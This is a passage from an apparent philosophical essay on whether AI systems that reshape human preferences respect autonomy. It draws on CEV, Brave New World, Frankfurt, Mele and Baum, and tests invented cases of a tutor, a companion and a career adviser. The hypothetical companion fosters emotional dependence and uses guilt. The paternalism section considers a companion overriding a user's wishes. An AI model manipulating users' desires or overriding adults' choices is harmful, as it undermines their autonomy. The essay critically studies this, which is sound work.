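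Yudkowsky names three things that should make the AI more cautious. A wish has *spread* if extrapolating it could give several different results. It has *muddle* if it contradicts itself, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. It has *distance* if the person today would need a long education to recognize it, or could never understand it at all. All three count more heavily against making something happen than against preventing something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now understand. The AI shouldn't fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecake that exists.

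Where people disagree, the AI leaves the choice to them. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on an alignment wiki, says that nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wants the AI to stop safely instead of guessing.

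He intends the extrapolation to be temporary. Its purpose is to find out what people would want to replace it with, and he hopes for a small set of background rules that leaves individuals to run their own lives. Arbital adds that the goal is too complicated for anyone's first attempt at a very advanced AI.

### A conditioned citizen

Nora, a hypothetical citizen of the World State, is a Beta. She likes her job and her soma, hates being alone, and is glad not to be an Alpha. On the schedule the Director describes, the voice under her pillow told her about 47,000 times how glad she was. Suppose an AI works out what she would want if she had full information.

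In one version of the story, the information makes her reject her conditioning. She learns that Alphas' work isn't as dreadful as the voice said, and that many people used to treasure marriage and solitude. She also learns about the voice itself, which upsets her because she has always thought her opinions were her own and wants them to be. Her idealized self advises her to try books and time alone, and the AI helps her get them.

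In the other version, she learns the same facts but keeps her tastes. The voice bothers her about as much as having been taught by their parents to like vegetables bothers most people. She can explain what solitude meant to people who loved it, but she still hates it. Her idealized self tells her to carry on as she is, so the AI has no reason to disturb the World State. Ruth is already in this position, since she knows how her companion changed her and doesn't mind.

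Both versions have a counterpart in the novel. Helmholtz Watson, a gifted writer of slogans, grows dissatisfied with his work and is eager to hear Shakespeare. But when the Savage reads him *Romeo and Juliet*, Helmholtz bursts out laughing at the idea of parents forcing their daughter to marry. Mond, the character closest to a fully informed adviser, would keep the citizens as they are.

The idealized Nora that the AI finds depends partly on how her tastes work. Some tastes rest on beliefs that facts can correct, such as the belief that Alphas are overworked. A Delta's horror of flowers comes from an electric shock, so there is no belief to correct. The philosopher Richard Brandt's version of the theory might help here, because it is based on the desires that would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Such exposure might gradually remove a learned fear, but the Director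 says the Deltas' fear will last for life.

It also depends on whether Nora still has a wish that opposes what she was conditioned to want. Mary can disown her craving for cake because she has another wish that opposes it. The Nora who rebels has such a wish, to hold opinions that are her own. If the State has conditioned that wish out of her, giving her more facts won't bring it back. Yudkowsky would extrapolate people only in ways they would want, but the AI would have to ask the conditioned Nora what those ways are, because the process has to climb, as he says, "from the foothills of your current self".

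Finally, the outcome depends on what designers count as idealizing Nora's preferences. They could require the AI to remove the effects of conditioning first, and then she would probably reject her old life. But they would have to decide which influences were conditioning and which were ordinary upbringing, and that decision would determine the result. Using idealized preferences as the goal therefore avoids a Huxleyan outcome only if some of a person's wishes would lead her, once informed, to reject what others have done to her. That is probably true of most adults now, because they formed many of their wants before they used AI. It is less certain for people who grow up with a system that shapes them.

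*Ideal Decisions* (2005) asks whether something is good for a person because her idealized self would choose it, or whether her idealized self would choose it because it is good. If the choice makes it good, Nora's contented life in the World State is good for her and she has made no mistake. If her idealized self only recognizes what is already good, conditioning may have damaged that ability. A critic who argues this needs another account of what is good for Nora, such as an objective list, which developers hoped to avoid writing.

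Extrapolating everyone together doesn't solve the problem. Yudkowsky starts from humanity as a whole partly because he worries that infants and people with brain damage, considered as individuals, might lack the complexity to want what others would call rescue. But in the World State, the majority who are supposed to rescue the Epsilons have been conditioned too. If their tastes survived extrapolation, the AI would find a great deal of coherence because the State has conditioned people to agree.

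### Whether one person can judge every life

Railton's adviser has to know what each possible life would be like. David Sobel, in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), doubts that one person could know this and still give a single verdict. Some lives depend on ignorance of the alternatives, so a person who knows city life can't also know at first hand what it is like to live in a closed religious community and never have imagined anything else. If the adviser tries lives one after another, the earlier ones affect how she experiences the later ones. If she forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, she has conflicting verdicts and no neutral way to choose between them.

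Connie Rosati argues in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995) that a person's character affects which features of a life she can appreciate. Someone able to appreciate every life would be so different from the original person that her advice might have no authority for that person. The objection applies to Nora, who would have to become able to love solitude to know what it is like for someone who loves it. By then the AI would already have undone part of her conditioning.

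A defender can reply that the adviser doesn't have to compare every possible life. One fact is enough to show that Fred is asking for the wrong box, and comparisons between very different lives may have no exact answer. Yudkowsky's caution about distance fits this reply. The reply works well for everyday mistakes but less well for Nora, because a life of books and solitude is far from her own.

Sobel adds that an adviser used to a far better life might think the original person's life not worth living and recommend death. A commenter on Arbital suggests giving the adviser only the knowledge and skills the actual person could learn with enough time. The adviser would then see her original self as misinformed rather than hopeless. This would help Nora, but an Epsilon's adviser would have little to add, because the State has damaged the Epsilon's brain so badly that he could learn little more.

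### Different routes and different people

The arguments people hear first affect how convincing later ones seem, and ten arguments can come in more than 3.6 million orders. If Nora hears Mond's case for stability before she reads *Othello*, she might see the play as a story about people who needed a better government. If she reads the play first, she ends up with the same information but might see Mond as the man who kept the play from her.

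Yudkowsky accepts that different possible futures for Fred would lead Fred to design different AIs. He answers that the AI should estimate the whole range of results and act only on what is predictable across them. This would stop the AI from acting on an accident of timing, but nobody knows how much it could still act on. There might be enough agreement to show that Fred doesn't want to be poisoned, but not enough to show whether Nora would want to be left alone.

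The order matters more if a persuasive AI chooses it. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, the computer engineer Wei Dai suggests that defending people against AI manipulation may require solving *metaphilosophy*, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and when to trust it. Dai thinks this may take at least several decades, judging by the pace of similar fields. An AI that aims to satisfy idealized preferences needs the same solution, because it has to distinguish people who have reflected well from people who were talked into their views.

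Even if each person reached a stable answer, different people's answers might conflict. Yudkowsky is hopeful partly because rival groups' hatreds work against each other, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. He also expects better information and reasoning to remove some disagreements. But he admits that 80% of people might not care about fairness even after extrapolation. They could then vote to let anyone with enough computing power create sentient beings and torture them, or to stop counting the other 20%.

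The rule for combining people's wishes can also give a small group too much power. In one bargaining scheme, a lottery picks one party to decide everything if the parties can't agree. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky agrees with Thomas Cederborg that this scheme is dangerous. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If a good future is worth 1, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to everyone else. Since that is less than zero, the 1% could demand almost everything in return for agreeing.

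### Changing people before the AI reads their values

Designers of any such scheme also have to choose whose values to count, how to find out what they are, and how to combine them. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls these choices standing, measurement and aggregation. He argues that designers can't leave them to the AI, because the AI can't start until someone has made them. Similarly, women in the United States first got the vote when men, who already had it, voted to give it to them.

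Someone who wants to control the result can interfere with each choice, or with the people it applies to. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, describes a country that loses the race to build an advanced AI, then kills everyone in the winning country. An AI that follows the values of everyone alive would then follow the killers' values. Other methods include forced assimilation, policies that raise or lower the birth rate of particular groups, and mass-producing AI systems that can vote.

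The World State grows and conditions its citizens, so it has already decided whose values an AI would count and what those values are. The AI could then follow those values faithfully and still carry out the Controllers' plan.

Baum thinks that extrapolation might avoid manipulation of people's current values but could be vulnerable to other kinds of manipulation. Full information should undo propaganda that depends on lies. It would free Nora if it led her to reject her conditioning, but not if her tastes survived it. It also can't restore the views of people whom a government has killed or never allowed to be born.

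Baum's definition of manipulation also includes good influences, such as teaching ethics. Designers therefore need a standard for telling good influence from bad, and they can't take it from society's values, because the standard helps to determine what those values are. Baum suggests, among other options, a hybrid AI that mainly maximizes experienced welfare and follows society's values where doing so reduces welfare only slightly. This would protect against Huxley's society less well than extrapolation alone, because contented citizens on soma have plenty of experienced welfare.

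### Taking values from an earlier time

Developers could try to avoid AI's influence by starting from what people valued before they used AI much. For Ruth, they would use the values she had before she had a companion. Nora has no such earlier values, so they would have to use those of people who lived before the World State.

Protecting people's old values also protects the mistakes in them. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have found interracial marriage disgusting, and might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to this. An AI that enforced the values of 1800 would have prevented much of the moral change since then, which is the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe.

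Extrapolating from the earlier date would avoid some of this, because the AI would estimate what people in 1800 would have thought with better information and more time. But people also change their values by living alongside those they were taught to despise. Yudkowsky's condition about growing up further together is supposed to capture such changes, and Muehlhauser and Helm single it out as especially vulnerable to criticism. The AI would have to predict the result of experiences nobody had had.

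An early date also has practical disadvantages. Recommendation systems influenced people years before chatbots did. The earlier the date, the less developers know about what individuals valued, and the more control they give to people who have since died. Arbital would extrapolate the preferences of everyone alive when the AI starts, partly because those people will have to live with the result.

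Developers could instead update the values over time but accept only some changes. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) and Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose different ways to do this, but someone must still decide which influences are acceptable.

### Who would check the answer

If the extrapolation recommends a world like Huxley's, the method may have failed, or wiser people may have learned something that people today haven't. Yudkowsky says that something in the future will horrify us even if things go well, so horror alone doesn't show that the recommendation is wrong.

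Arbital illustrates the dilemma with ancient Greeks who build a superintelligence. If they gave it their own values, it would pursue glorious deaths in battle. If they extrapolated their values but checked the result before acting on it, they might reject it because nobody in it died gloriously. If they refused on principle to check, a fault in the program might turn their world into paperclips.

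Yudkowsky's tentative solution is a *Last Judge*, a tolerant, broad-minded person who looks at the outcome and says yes or no. The judge can stop the AI but can't adjust the result, because adjusting it would amount to taking over the world. Arbital suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn only that the judge refused.

Arbital also describes a check based on the wishes of the project's contributors. The AI would extrapolate these wishes separately and use them to approve or reject the result for humanity. If the result was rejected, the AI would try again without the parts of anyone's reasoning that would ignore other people's welfare if given unchecked power. If the second result also failed the check, the AI would shut down.

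This check might catch cruelty, but it is poor at detecting a Huxleyan answer. If the method of extrapolation wrongly favours contentment, it could do so for the contributors too. A living judge doesn't share that fault but could be biased by their upbringing. A judge raised in the World State would probably reject a free society after one look at its jealousy, illness and old age.

Someone today judging the extrapolation would learn more from how it reached its answer than from how strange the answer looked. For example, people might have given up art after understanding it and finding something they valued more, or they might simply have lost interest in it along the way. Similarly, Yudkowsky could accept handing the world to a volition that nobody understands, but he would want a reason for doing so that people could understand.

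His rules about coherence would also make a Huxleyan answer hard to carry out. They require more agreement for steering everyone into one narrow kind of life than for preventing a disaster, and they allow even distant future selves to object. But in the same paper he questions whether to fix these rules at the start, because requiring so much agreement might stop people from correcting the programmers' mistakes.

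Yudkowsky sets a much stricter limit on one person helping another. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper must accept his decision, because people are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and too quick to interfere. He says that different precautions apply to a superintelligence. An AI that followed the human rule couldn't change Ruth against her will because a wiser Ruth would want it, but it would also have to leave Nora in the World State if she heard the case against it and disagreed.

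## Reflective endorsement and autonomy as limits on influence

Yudkowsky's rule for one person helping another limits the means and leaves the result open. Developers could similarly limit how an AI may change people, whatever outcome it aims at. The AI would not need to work out what a wiser Ruth would want, but somebody would have to say which ways of changing her leave her *autonomous*, meaning that she still governs her life by her own desires and reasons. Philosophers disagree about what makes a desire someone's own, and by one influential answer most of Huxley's citizens are autonomous.

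### Endorsing one's own desires

In the terms of Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Mary's craving for cake is a first-order desire, and her wish not to have that craving is a second-order one. A doctor who treats addicts might have a second-order desire to feel their craving, to understand it, without wanting to act on it. Someone who wants a desire to be the one that moves them to act has what Frankfurt calls a *second-order volition*. A creature with no second-order volitions is a *wanton*. It may reason well about how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires it acts on.

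Frankfurt compares three addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict hates his craving and struggles against it, but always loses. The wanton addict never asks whether he wants to be an addict. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to renew it if it began to fade. Frankfurt holds that the willing addict takes the drug freely, because he is acting on the desire he wants to act on.

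In *Brave New World*, Bernard Marx, an Alpha who has never fitted in, asks Lenina Crowne to imagine being free and not enslaved by conditioning. She doesn't know what he means and says she is already free to have the most wonderful time. Bernard resembles the unwilling addict, while Lenina resembles the willing one, since she wants soma and is glad to want it. The State's sleep-teaching aims directly at this second level by teaching Betas to be glad that they are Betas.

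Frankfurt distinguishes acting freely from having a free will. The willing addict's will is not free, because the craving would move him even if he hated it. The same may be true of Lenina. But this distinction gives critics of the World State only a weak objection, because a better-designed State could leave its citizens able to act on other desires and ensure that they never wished to. Frankfurt sees "no incoherence" in someone else being responsible for a person's having free will. Pomona College's lecture notes on the paper raise the question of whether it matters how a person's desires came to agree with one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), it doesn't matter on accounts that require only such agreement. The person need not have done anything to acquire her higher-order attitudes, and those attitudes need not be rational or well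 informed.

A critic could ask whether Lenina's approval of her desires is her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains why this leads to a regress. If a person needs a third-order desire to endorse her second-order one, she needs a fourth to endorse the third, and so on. Frankfurt answers that she can end the regress by committing herself so decisively that no further question arises. This works for someone who has thought hard about her career, but it also works for Lenina, because her conditioning has given her the same kind of certainty.

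Gerald Dworkin's version, in *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981), does better. He agrees that autonomous people identify with what motivates them, but adds that the process of identifying must meet certain procedural constraints. Nothing may influence the process in ways that make it "in some way alien to the individual" (quoted in Vice, *Personal Autonomy*, 1999). The recordings played to sleeping children in *Brave New World* surely influence the process in this way. But the verdict then depends on the added condition, which needs an account of which influences are alien. Vice argues that some people meet both of Dworkin's conditions and still lack autonomy.

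Dworkin later dropped the requirement of identification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* reports that he instead required the capacity to ask whether one identifies with one's desires. Bernard has that capacity, but Lenina seems to lack it, since she can't understand his question. This version therefore gives grounds for condemning the World State's treatment of most of its citizens, but not for objecting to Ruth's companion, because Ruth can ask the question and answers yes.

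### Asking how a desire arose

Other philosophers look at a desire's history. John Christman proposed three conditions in 1991, which Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes before criticizing them. Roughly, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. She did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
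2. Her lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection was at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Nora, the Beta from the previous section, probably fails the second condition. She was asleep during her lessons, and the lessons also trained the judgement she would need to object to them.

A case from Mele's later book *Autonomous Agents* (1995) shows why it seems to matter how a person acquired her values. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because, over many years, she has come to value that life. Beth is equally talented but has other interests. Their dean wants Beth to work more, so he has brainwashers secretly give her values just like Ann's. Afterward, Beth reflects on her new devotion to work and endorses it completely. Frankfurt's account can't distinguish the two women, since their desires now have the same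 structure. Most readers think Ann governs her life and the dean has taken over Beth's.

A defender of Frankfurt can reply that, although the dean wronged the old Beth, Beth is now a new person in this respect, and what she does from now on is as much her own as what Ann does. This reply is more plausible the longer Beth lives with her new values. If she has worked happily for thirty years, it would be strange to tell her that the books she wrote express somebody else's wishes.

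Ruth's history is harder to judge than Beth's because Ruth changed slowly. If someone had shown her the whole five years in advance, she would probably have resisted. But if she had paid attention one week at a time, she might have seen only a good drama and a missed rehearsal, and had no reason to object. Christman's first condition therefore gives different results depending on how much of the process she looks at. An AI that changes people in small steps could pass the weekly version of this test without hiding anything.

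Ordinary upbringing causes the most trouble for historical accounts. Parents give children a language, manners and usually a religion, or none, long before the children can assess them. Suppose a man fought his piano lessons for six years as a boy and now, at forty, loves playing. He resisted the development of this desire while paying full attention to it, so on a strict reading of the first condition, his love of the piano isn't autonomous. A girl whose parents raised her in a closed sect might never have thought of resisting. Whether her desires count as autonomous depends on whether the sect inhibited her reflection, which her parents would dispute because they see what they did as teaching.

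Mele's later account focuses on influences that bypass a person's capacity to assess and control her values. This explains what the dean did to Beth, who had that capacity, but a two-year-old has very little of it to bypass. Some philosophers accept the most radical conclusion, that any cause outside a person's control undermines autonomy. On that view, Ruth's companion is no worse than her parents, so the view is useless for choosing between ways of building an AI.

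Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, requires values to have a history free of coercion and manipulation. This is sensible, but it relies on already knowing what manipulation is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such accounts are incomplete if they only stipulate which influences are bad. One way to complete them is to ask whether an influence leaves the person less able to recognize and act on good reasons. By this standard, teaching a child to read is usually liberating, even though nobody asked her. The conditioning that gives Deltas a horror of flowers clearly fails this standard, because no fact about flowers could change their reaction. For Ruth, the evidence would be how she responds to a good reason, such as whether she goes to an old friend who falls ill and asks for her.

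C. S. Lewis drew the line elsewhere in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He compared traditional teachers to grown birds teaching young ones to fly, and modern conditioners to poultry-keepers, who shape birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. The essay *On the abolition of man* explains that Lewis based his case on moral realism, the view that there are moral truths which cultures have recognized rather than invented. On that view, the same standard applies to teachers and pupils. A reader can accept part of the comparison without accepting moral realism. Parents who teach honesty generally think they ought to be honest too, whereas Mond reads Shakespeare and bans it for everybody else. But the sect's leaders may also believe everything they teach, and their sincerity doesn't excuse the sect.

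Many of these cases also have a manipulator. In *Freedom and Indoctrination*, Garnett argues that a loss of what he calls social autonomy explains both ordinary indoctrination and the more fanciful examples. Philosophers who think the wrong lies in one person's control over another would need a further argument to cover an AI whose training has rewarded it for changing people when nobody intended that. A standard based on what happened to the person's ability to reason applies whether or not anyone intended the change.

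### Preferences about how preferences change

Developers could ask each user instead of settling this dispute themselves. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of preference they could ask about. *Meta-preferences* are preferences about which preferences to have, such as a wish to be less prejudiced. *Preference-change preferences* are about the process that forms preferences. Someone may be happy to become a vegetarian but object to being hypnotised into it.

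The model of Carroll and colleagues leaves out how people say they are willing to change, which would distinguish Bob's case from Diana's even though the two have identical scores. Bob's original self would presumably reject a feed that turns him into a conspiracy theorist without telling him. Diana has accepted being pushed when she is tired, because she hired a trainer to do that.

Franklin and colleagues distinguish permissible change from manipulation mainly by what the person understands about it. They draw on the philosopher Ben Colburn, who objects to subliminal influence because it leaves people unable to understand correctly why they have their preferences. This view rules out manipulation and deliberately induced addiction but accepts learning and working on one's own character. They also cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who calls an influence manipulative if it does not engage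 people's capacity for reflective choice. Another warning sign is *sludge*, friction that serves the company at the user's expense, such as a cancellation page with eleven steps.

These criteria cover design as well as persuasion. In Franklin and colleagues' framework, people's surroundings and abilities affect what they want, and their behaviour and preferences affect each other. A person who watches short videos every evening because they are the easiest thing to start may come to prefer them. Nobody has argued for short videos, so a rule that covered only what an AI says would miss this change.

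But something has to form people's preferences about change, too. Franklin and colleagues accept that people resolve conflicts among their preferences inconsistently, depending on the setting and how the choice is presented. They also warn that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one. A man who vaguely wishes he liked opera doesn't want an AI to take away his love of football. And Nora might sincerely say she approves of sleep-teaching because sleep-teaching taught her to approve of it. Asking people works best with adults, before the AI has had much influence on their answers.

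### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences should not be the target of alignment. If someone's informed preferences change through drift, choice or a new way of life, the later ones need not be more rational than the earlier ones, so an AI can't determine which to serve from the preferences alone. They propose that an AI should instead meet the standards of its role, which the people affected should negotiate. For a general assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant.

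They suggest that an ideal assistant would be uncertain about what the person wants and wouldn't assume that a preference in one setting holds in another. When a choice is hard because the options can't be compared, it would help the person understand them without pretending to know which is best. It would put the person's values ahead of a passing request, and let those values grow without manipulating or restricting them. It would also respect other people, so it might try to talk an angry user out of revenge.

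Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this is closer to existing practice than it sounds. When developers ask raters to compare two chatbot answers, they usually ask which is more helpful, truthful or harmless, not which the rater would enjoy more. The ratings are then evidence of which answer better meets a standard. This fairly describes the instructions that raters get, but it is less true of hearts and thumbs-up from ordinary users, who get no such instructions.

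Roles explain some differences in acceptable influence that consent alone does not. A trainer may nag and a doctor may refuse a request for antibiotics, but a librarian who did either would be overstepping. People can know what to expect from each without negotiating every action. But the standard for a good assistant is circular. It is supposed to settle which changes in values are acceptable, yet it allows those that come through "normatively acceptable" exploration and reflection. A role can also be bad even when everyone accepts it. The nurse who shocks the babies in Huxley's hatchery is doing her job well by standards her whole society shares.

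Kanwal and Tran's Constructive Alignment tries to make such limits measurable. Its rule about factual errors is the most promising part for this purpose, and they report that students' preferences about education changed when someone corrected the mistaken theories behind them. Their requirement to keep options open also improves on counting options. Researchers often measure *empowerment* by how strongly a person's actions affect which future states they can reach. Kanwal and Tran consider this insufficient because an AI can leave those states within a person's reach while narrowing what the person is able to believe or care about. Ruth's viola is still in the cupboard, so she has lost little by the usual measure, but she may have lost a good deal by theirs.

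They would scale the requirements to a system's influence, so a calculator needs no such limits and a companion that remembers years of conversation needs strict ones. This makes sense, but nobody can directly observe a system's influence or a person's preferences. An AI has to infer preferences from behaviour and conversation, and Kanwal and Tran cite decades of research showing that people partly construct their preferences while answering questions about them. For example, asking Ruth in a monthly survey whether she misses her friends may cause her to miss them.

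### Four tests on three cases

Simpler tests may be good enough in practice. Developers could ask whether a person consented to an influence beforehand, whether they approve of it afterwards, whether they know about it, and whether they can undo it. Three invented cases show how well these tests work.

Leo needs to pass a music exam and has no interest in opera. His AI tutor plays him scenes and explains them well, and by June he loves opera and spends most of his spare money on tickets. Marta, recently widowed, talks to an AI companion that remembers everything, takes over her small decisions and sounds hurt when she leaves. After a year she can't face a day without it. Tom wants to be an architect. His AI career adviser, trained on users' satisfaction, gives him honest advice about costs, competition and easier jobs. Over eight years his plans become more modest, and he ends up in a job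 he likes well enough and stops thinking about buildings.

| Test | Leo's tutor | Marta's companion | Tom's adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent beforehand | Fails: he agreed to lessons, not a new passion | Passes: she accepted a warning about attachment | Passes: he asked for every piece of advice |
| Approval afterwards | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Disclosure | Passes: he knows what the tutor is doing | Passes: she knows how it works and stays | Passes: nobody hid anything |
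| Reversibility | Fails: he can't decide to stop loving opera | Fails: leaving is very painful | Passes at first: he can still apply |

The tutor fails two of the four tests, the companion fails one, and the adviser fails none. Many people would rank the three from worst to best in nearly the opposite order. Requiring an AI to pass all four tests would rule out Leo's tutor, but requiring it to pass at least one would allow all three.

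Requiring informed consent doesn't work in Leo's case, because nobody can give informed consent to a love they can't yet imagine. If it were required, teachers would have to avoid anything their pupils might come to care about. Leo could instead give the tutor general permission to broaden his tastes, much as people take up an art in order to appreciate it better. But a permission broad enough to cover opera might also cover a companion that increased Marta's taste for its own company. Consent is inadequate in Tom's case because he agreed to each piece of advice but never had to decide whether he wanted eight years of it to lower his ambitions.

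Approval afterwards can't distinguish the cases, since all three people are pleased and the AI has influenced the person judging the result. Asking people whether they approve is a useful test only when they say no, as with the Claude users who immediately regretted sending a message the AI had drafted. It would be better to ask Marta after a month without the companion than during a conversation with it, though grief might affect her judgment.

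Disclosure works against tricks that depend on secrecy. It does little for Marta, just as a smoker can read the warning on the packet and still light a cigarette. And the company can't disclose the overall effect of Tom's adviser if nobody has measured it. Suppose a randomized trial found that, within five years, 30 of every 100 people without the adviser applied to study architecture, compared with 20 of every 100 people with it. The company could then tell Tom that its product reduces applications by a third, which he couldn't learn from any record of his own conversations. It still couldn't tell him whether he was one of the ten people per hundred the adviser had put off, or whether those ten were better off.

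A test of reversibility would rule out most deep attachments, including good ones. Losing her sister would hurt Marta, just as losing the companion would. It matters more whether she can still live another way, and her dependence has reduced that ability if she can no longer make small decisions or telephone her sister without the companion's help. Leo's love of opera hasn't done that to him. Tom can formally reverse his decision for years, but his chances shrink as he gets older, and he would need to want to. An AI can leave every option open and still pass the test when the person no longer has any wish to change.

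The tests would work better if they applied to the total change over years. Tom, for example, could write down at the start what he hoped for and when he wanted to be reminded of it. After three years, the adviser would show him the note and let him decide whether he had matured or just given up on what he wanted. He might laugh at the note, but he would at least have the view of his earlier self, whom the adviser hadn't yet influenced.

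### Rules now in force

Companies have begun to write limits like these into their instructions for chatbots. In the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, Anthropic tells Claude not to flatter people or encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in their real interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. If a user relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it while helping the person find support elsewhere. Anthropic adds a version of the disclosure test: if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong.

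These instructions would count against Marta's companion, especially its hurt tone when she leaves. They are weaker in Tom's case, because his adviser could comfortably disclose every sentence. They also leave Claude to judge what a user would endorse on reflection, usually from one side of a few conversations. That judgement doesn't measure whether the user's wants have changed over a year, or what they would have been without Claude.

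OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, contains a rule against sycophancy. In October 2025 the company added a section on respecting users' ties to the real world, which discourages behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. The new section addresses the right problem, but a reviewer who checks answers against it may find nothing wrong with any of them. To find effects like those in the French trial, a company also has to track what happens in its users' lives.

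The European Union's AI Act makes some influence illegal. Franklin and colleagues quote the 2021 draft, which prohibited "subliminal techniques" that materially distort a person's behaviour and cause physical or psychological harm. The version lawmakers adopted in 2024 also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and it applies whether distorting behaviour is their aim or their effect. To be banned, a technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers exploiting people's vulnerability because of age, disability or their social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since February 2025.

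This law concerns decisions and harm. It could apply to a companion that tricked a lonely user into spending her savings, but changing what somebody wants is not in itself an offence. Ruth has suffered no harm that she recognizes, and Tom's adviser didn't use a manipulative technique. A regulator would also have to show what people would otherwise have decided. That is hard for one person and much easier for a large group in a trial, but the ban doesn't itself require companies to run such trials.

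### The charge of paternalism

Every limit on influence requires someone to decide which influences are bad for people, and those people may disagree. Marta, a widow, might ask her AI companion for another hour of conversation at midnight. If it refuses because she ought to see more of her family, it has decided how she should live. Withholding its company is also a way of changing what she wants, so an AI that talks to people every day has no neutral way to behave.

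In *Brave New World? Human Welfare and Paternalistic AI*, Sunstein is fairly hopeful about "choice engines", AI systems that help people choose products. Consumers often lack information, and they give too much weight to the present, which harms their future selves. Someone might buy a cheap refrigerator and then pay higher electricity bills for fifteen years. A choice engine could point this out and still let them buy it. Because it can adapt to each person, it need not impose one idea of a good purchase on people who care about different things. Sunstein also warns that companies with their own interests could use such systems to exploit the same biases, and that the systems could become manipulative.

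His case is strong when people's goals don't change. Nearly everyone wants to pay less for the same refrigerator, so correcting their arithmetic serves a goal they already have. Franklin and colleagues similarly describe the wider position, *libertarian paternalism*, as guiding people towards their own goals without changing those goals. This doesn't settle which of Ruth's goals are her own. A choice engine would recommend more dramas if it served her present goals, but serving her old ones would mean trying to change her back.

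In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) discuss AI that promotes flourishing, which includes health, meaning and close relationships as well as satisfaction. They accept that such AI can easily become paternalistic, particularly if it nudges everyone towards a narrow set of values in the name of benevolence. They propose letting users choose what the AI should aim at. Some may want an AI that follows instructions, while others may want one that holds them to long-term goals. They call the second arrangement *consented guidance* and contrast it with *technocratic imposition*, in which the designers choose the AI's aims.

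Marta could use this to set her companion to stop at eleven o'clock, but at midnight she might ask it to remove the limit. If the companion agrees at once, the limit is useless, and if it never agrees, she is bound by a decision she can no longer change. A reasonable compromise would let her cancel the limit whenever she liked, with the change taking effect the next day. This still favours what she wants when she is planning over what she wants when she is lonely at night. Franklin and colleagues point out that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the emotional parts of their lives, so even a rule that favours calm reflection is not neutral.

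Letting users choose settings also doesn't remove the designers' influence. Many people keep the default, and someone has to choose it. If users can change the AI's aim at any time, a system that gains from their dependence could lead them to choose more dependence. So even when users consent to an AI's guidance, the other limits are needed to protect that consent.

A distinction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reduces the conflict. *Basic* autonomy is the status of being responsible and able to speak for oneself. Any plausible account must grant it to most adults, and it protects them from other people's interference. *Ideal* autonomy is complete freedom from manipulative and distorting influences, which few or no people achieve. A developer who noticed that Ruth fell short of the ideal and took away her dramas would be treating an ordinary adult like a child. But the ideal can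 still guide what the developer builds. It is a reason not to make the companion sound hurt when people leave, which restricts the product without forbidding Ruth anything.

This answer covers tactics that nobody asked for, such as guilt at the end of a conversation or a cancellation page with eleven steps. It is less convincing when users ask for the influence. Some people want a companion that says it misses them, and a company that refuses to sell one has overruled them, perhaps rightly. The case for refusing is weak if the only evidence is that the designers find the relationship sad. It is stronger for children, who don't yet have basic autonomy, and for products that trials have shown to leave people worse off by their own earlier standards.

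An adviser that kept urging Tom to apply would also be deciding for him that ambition suits him, and he might spend his thirties failing at something he could happily have given up. If it instead told him what usually happens to people who take its advice, it would leave more of the decision to him, though the company would still have to choose which outcomes to count.
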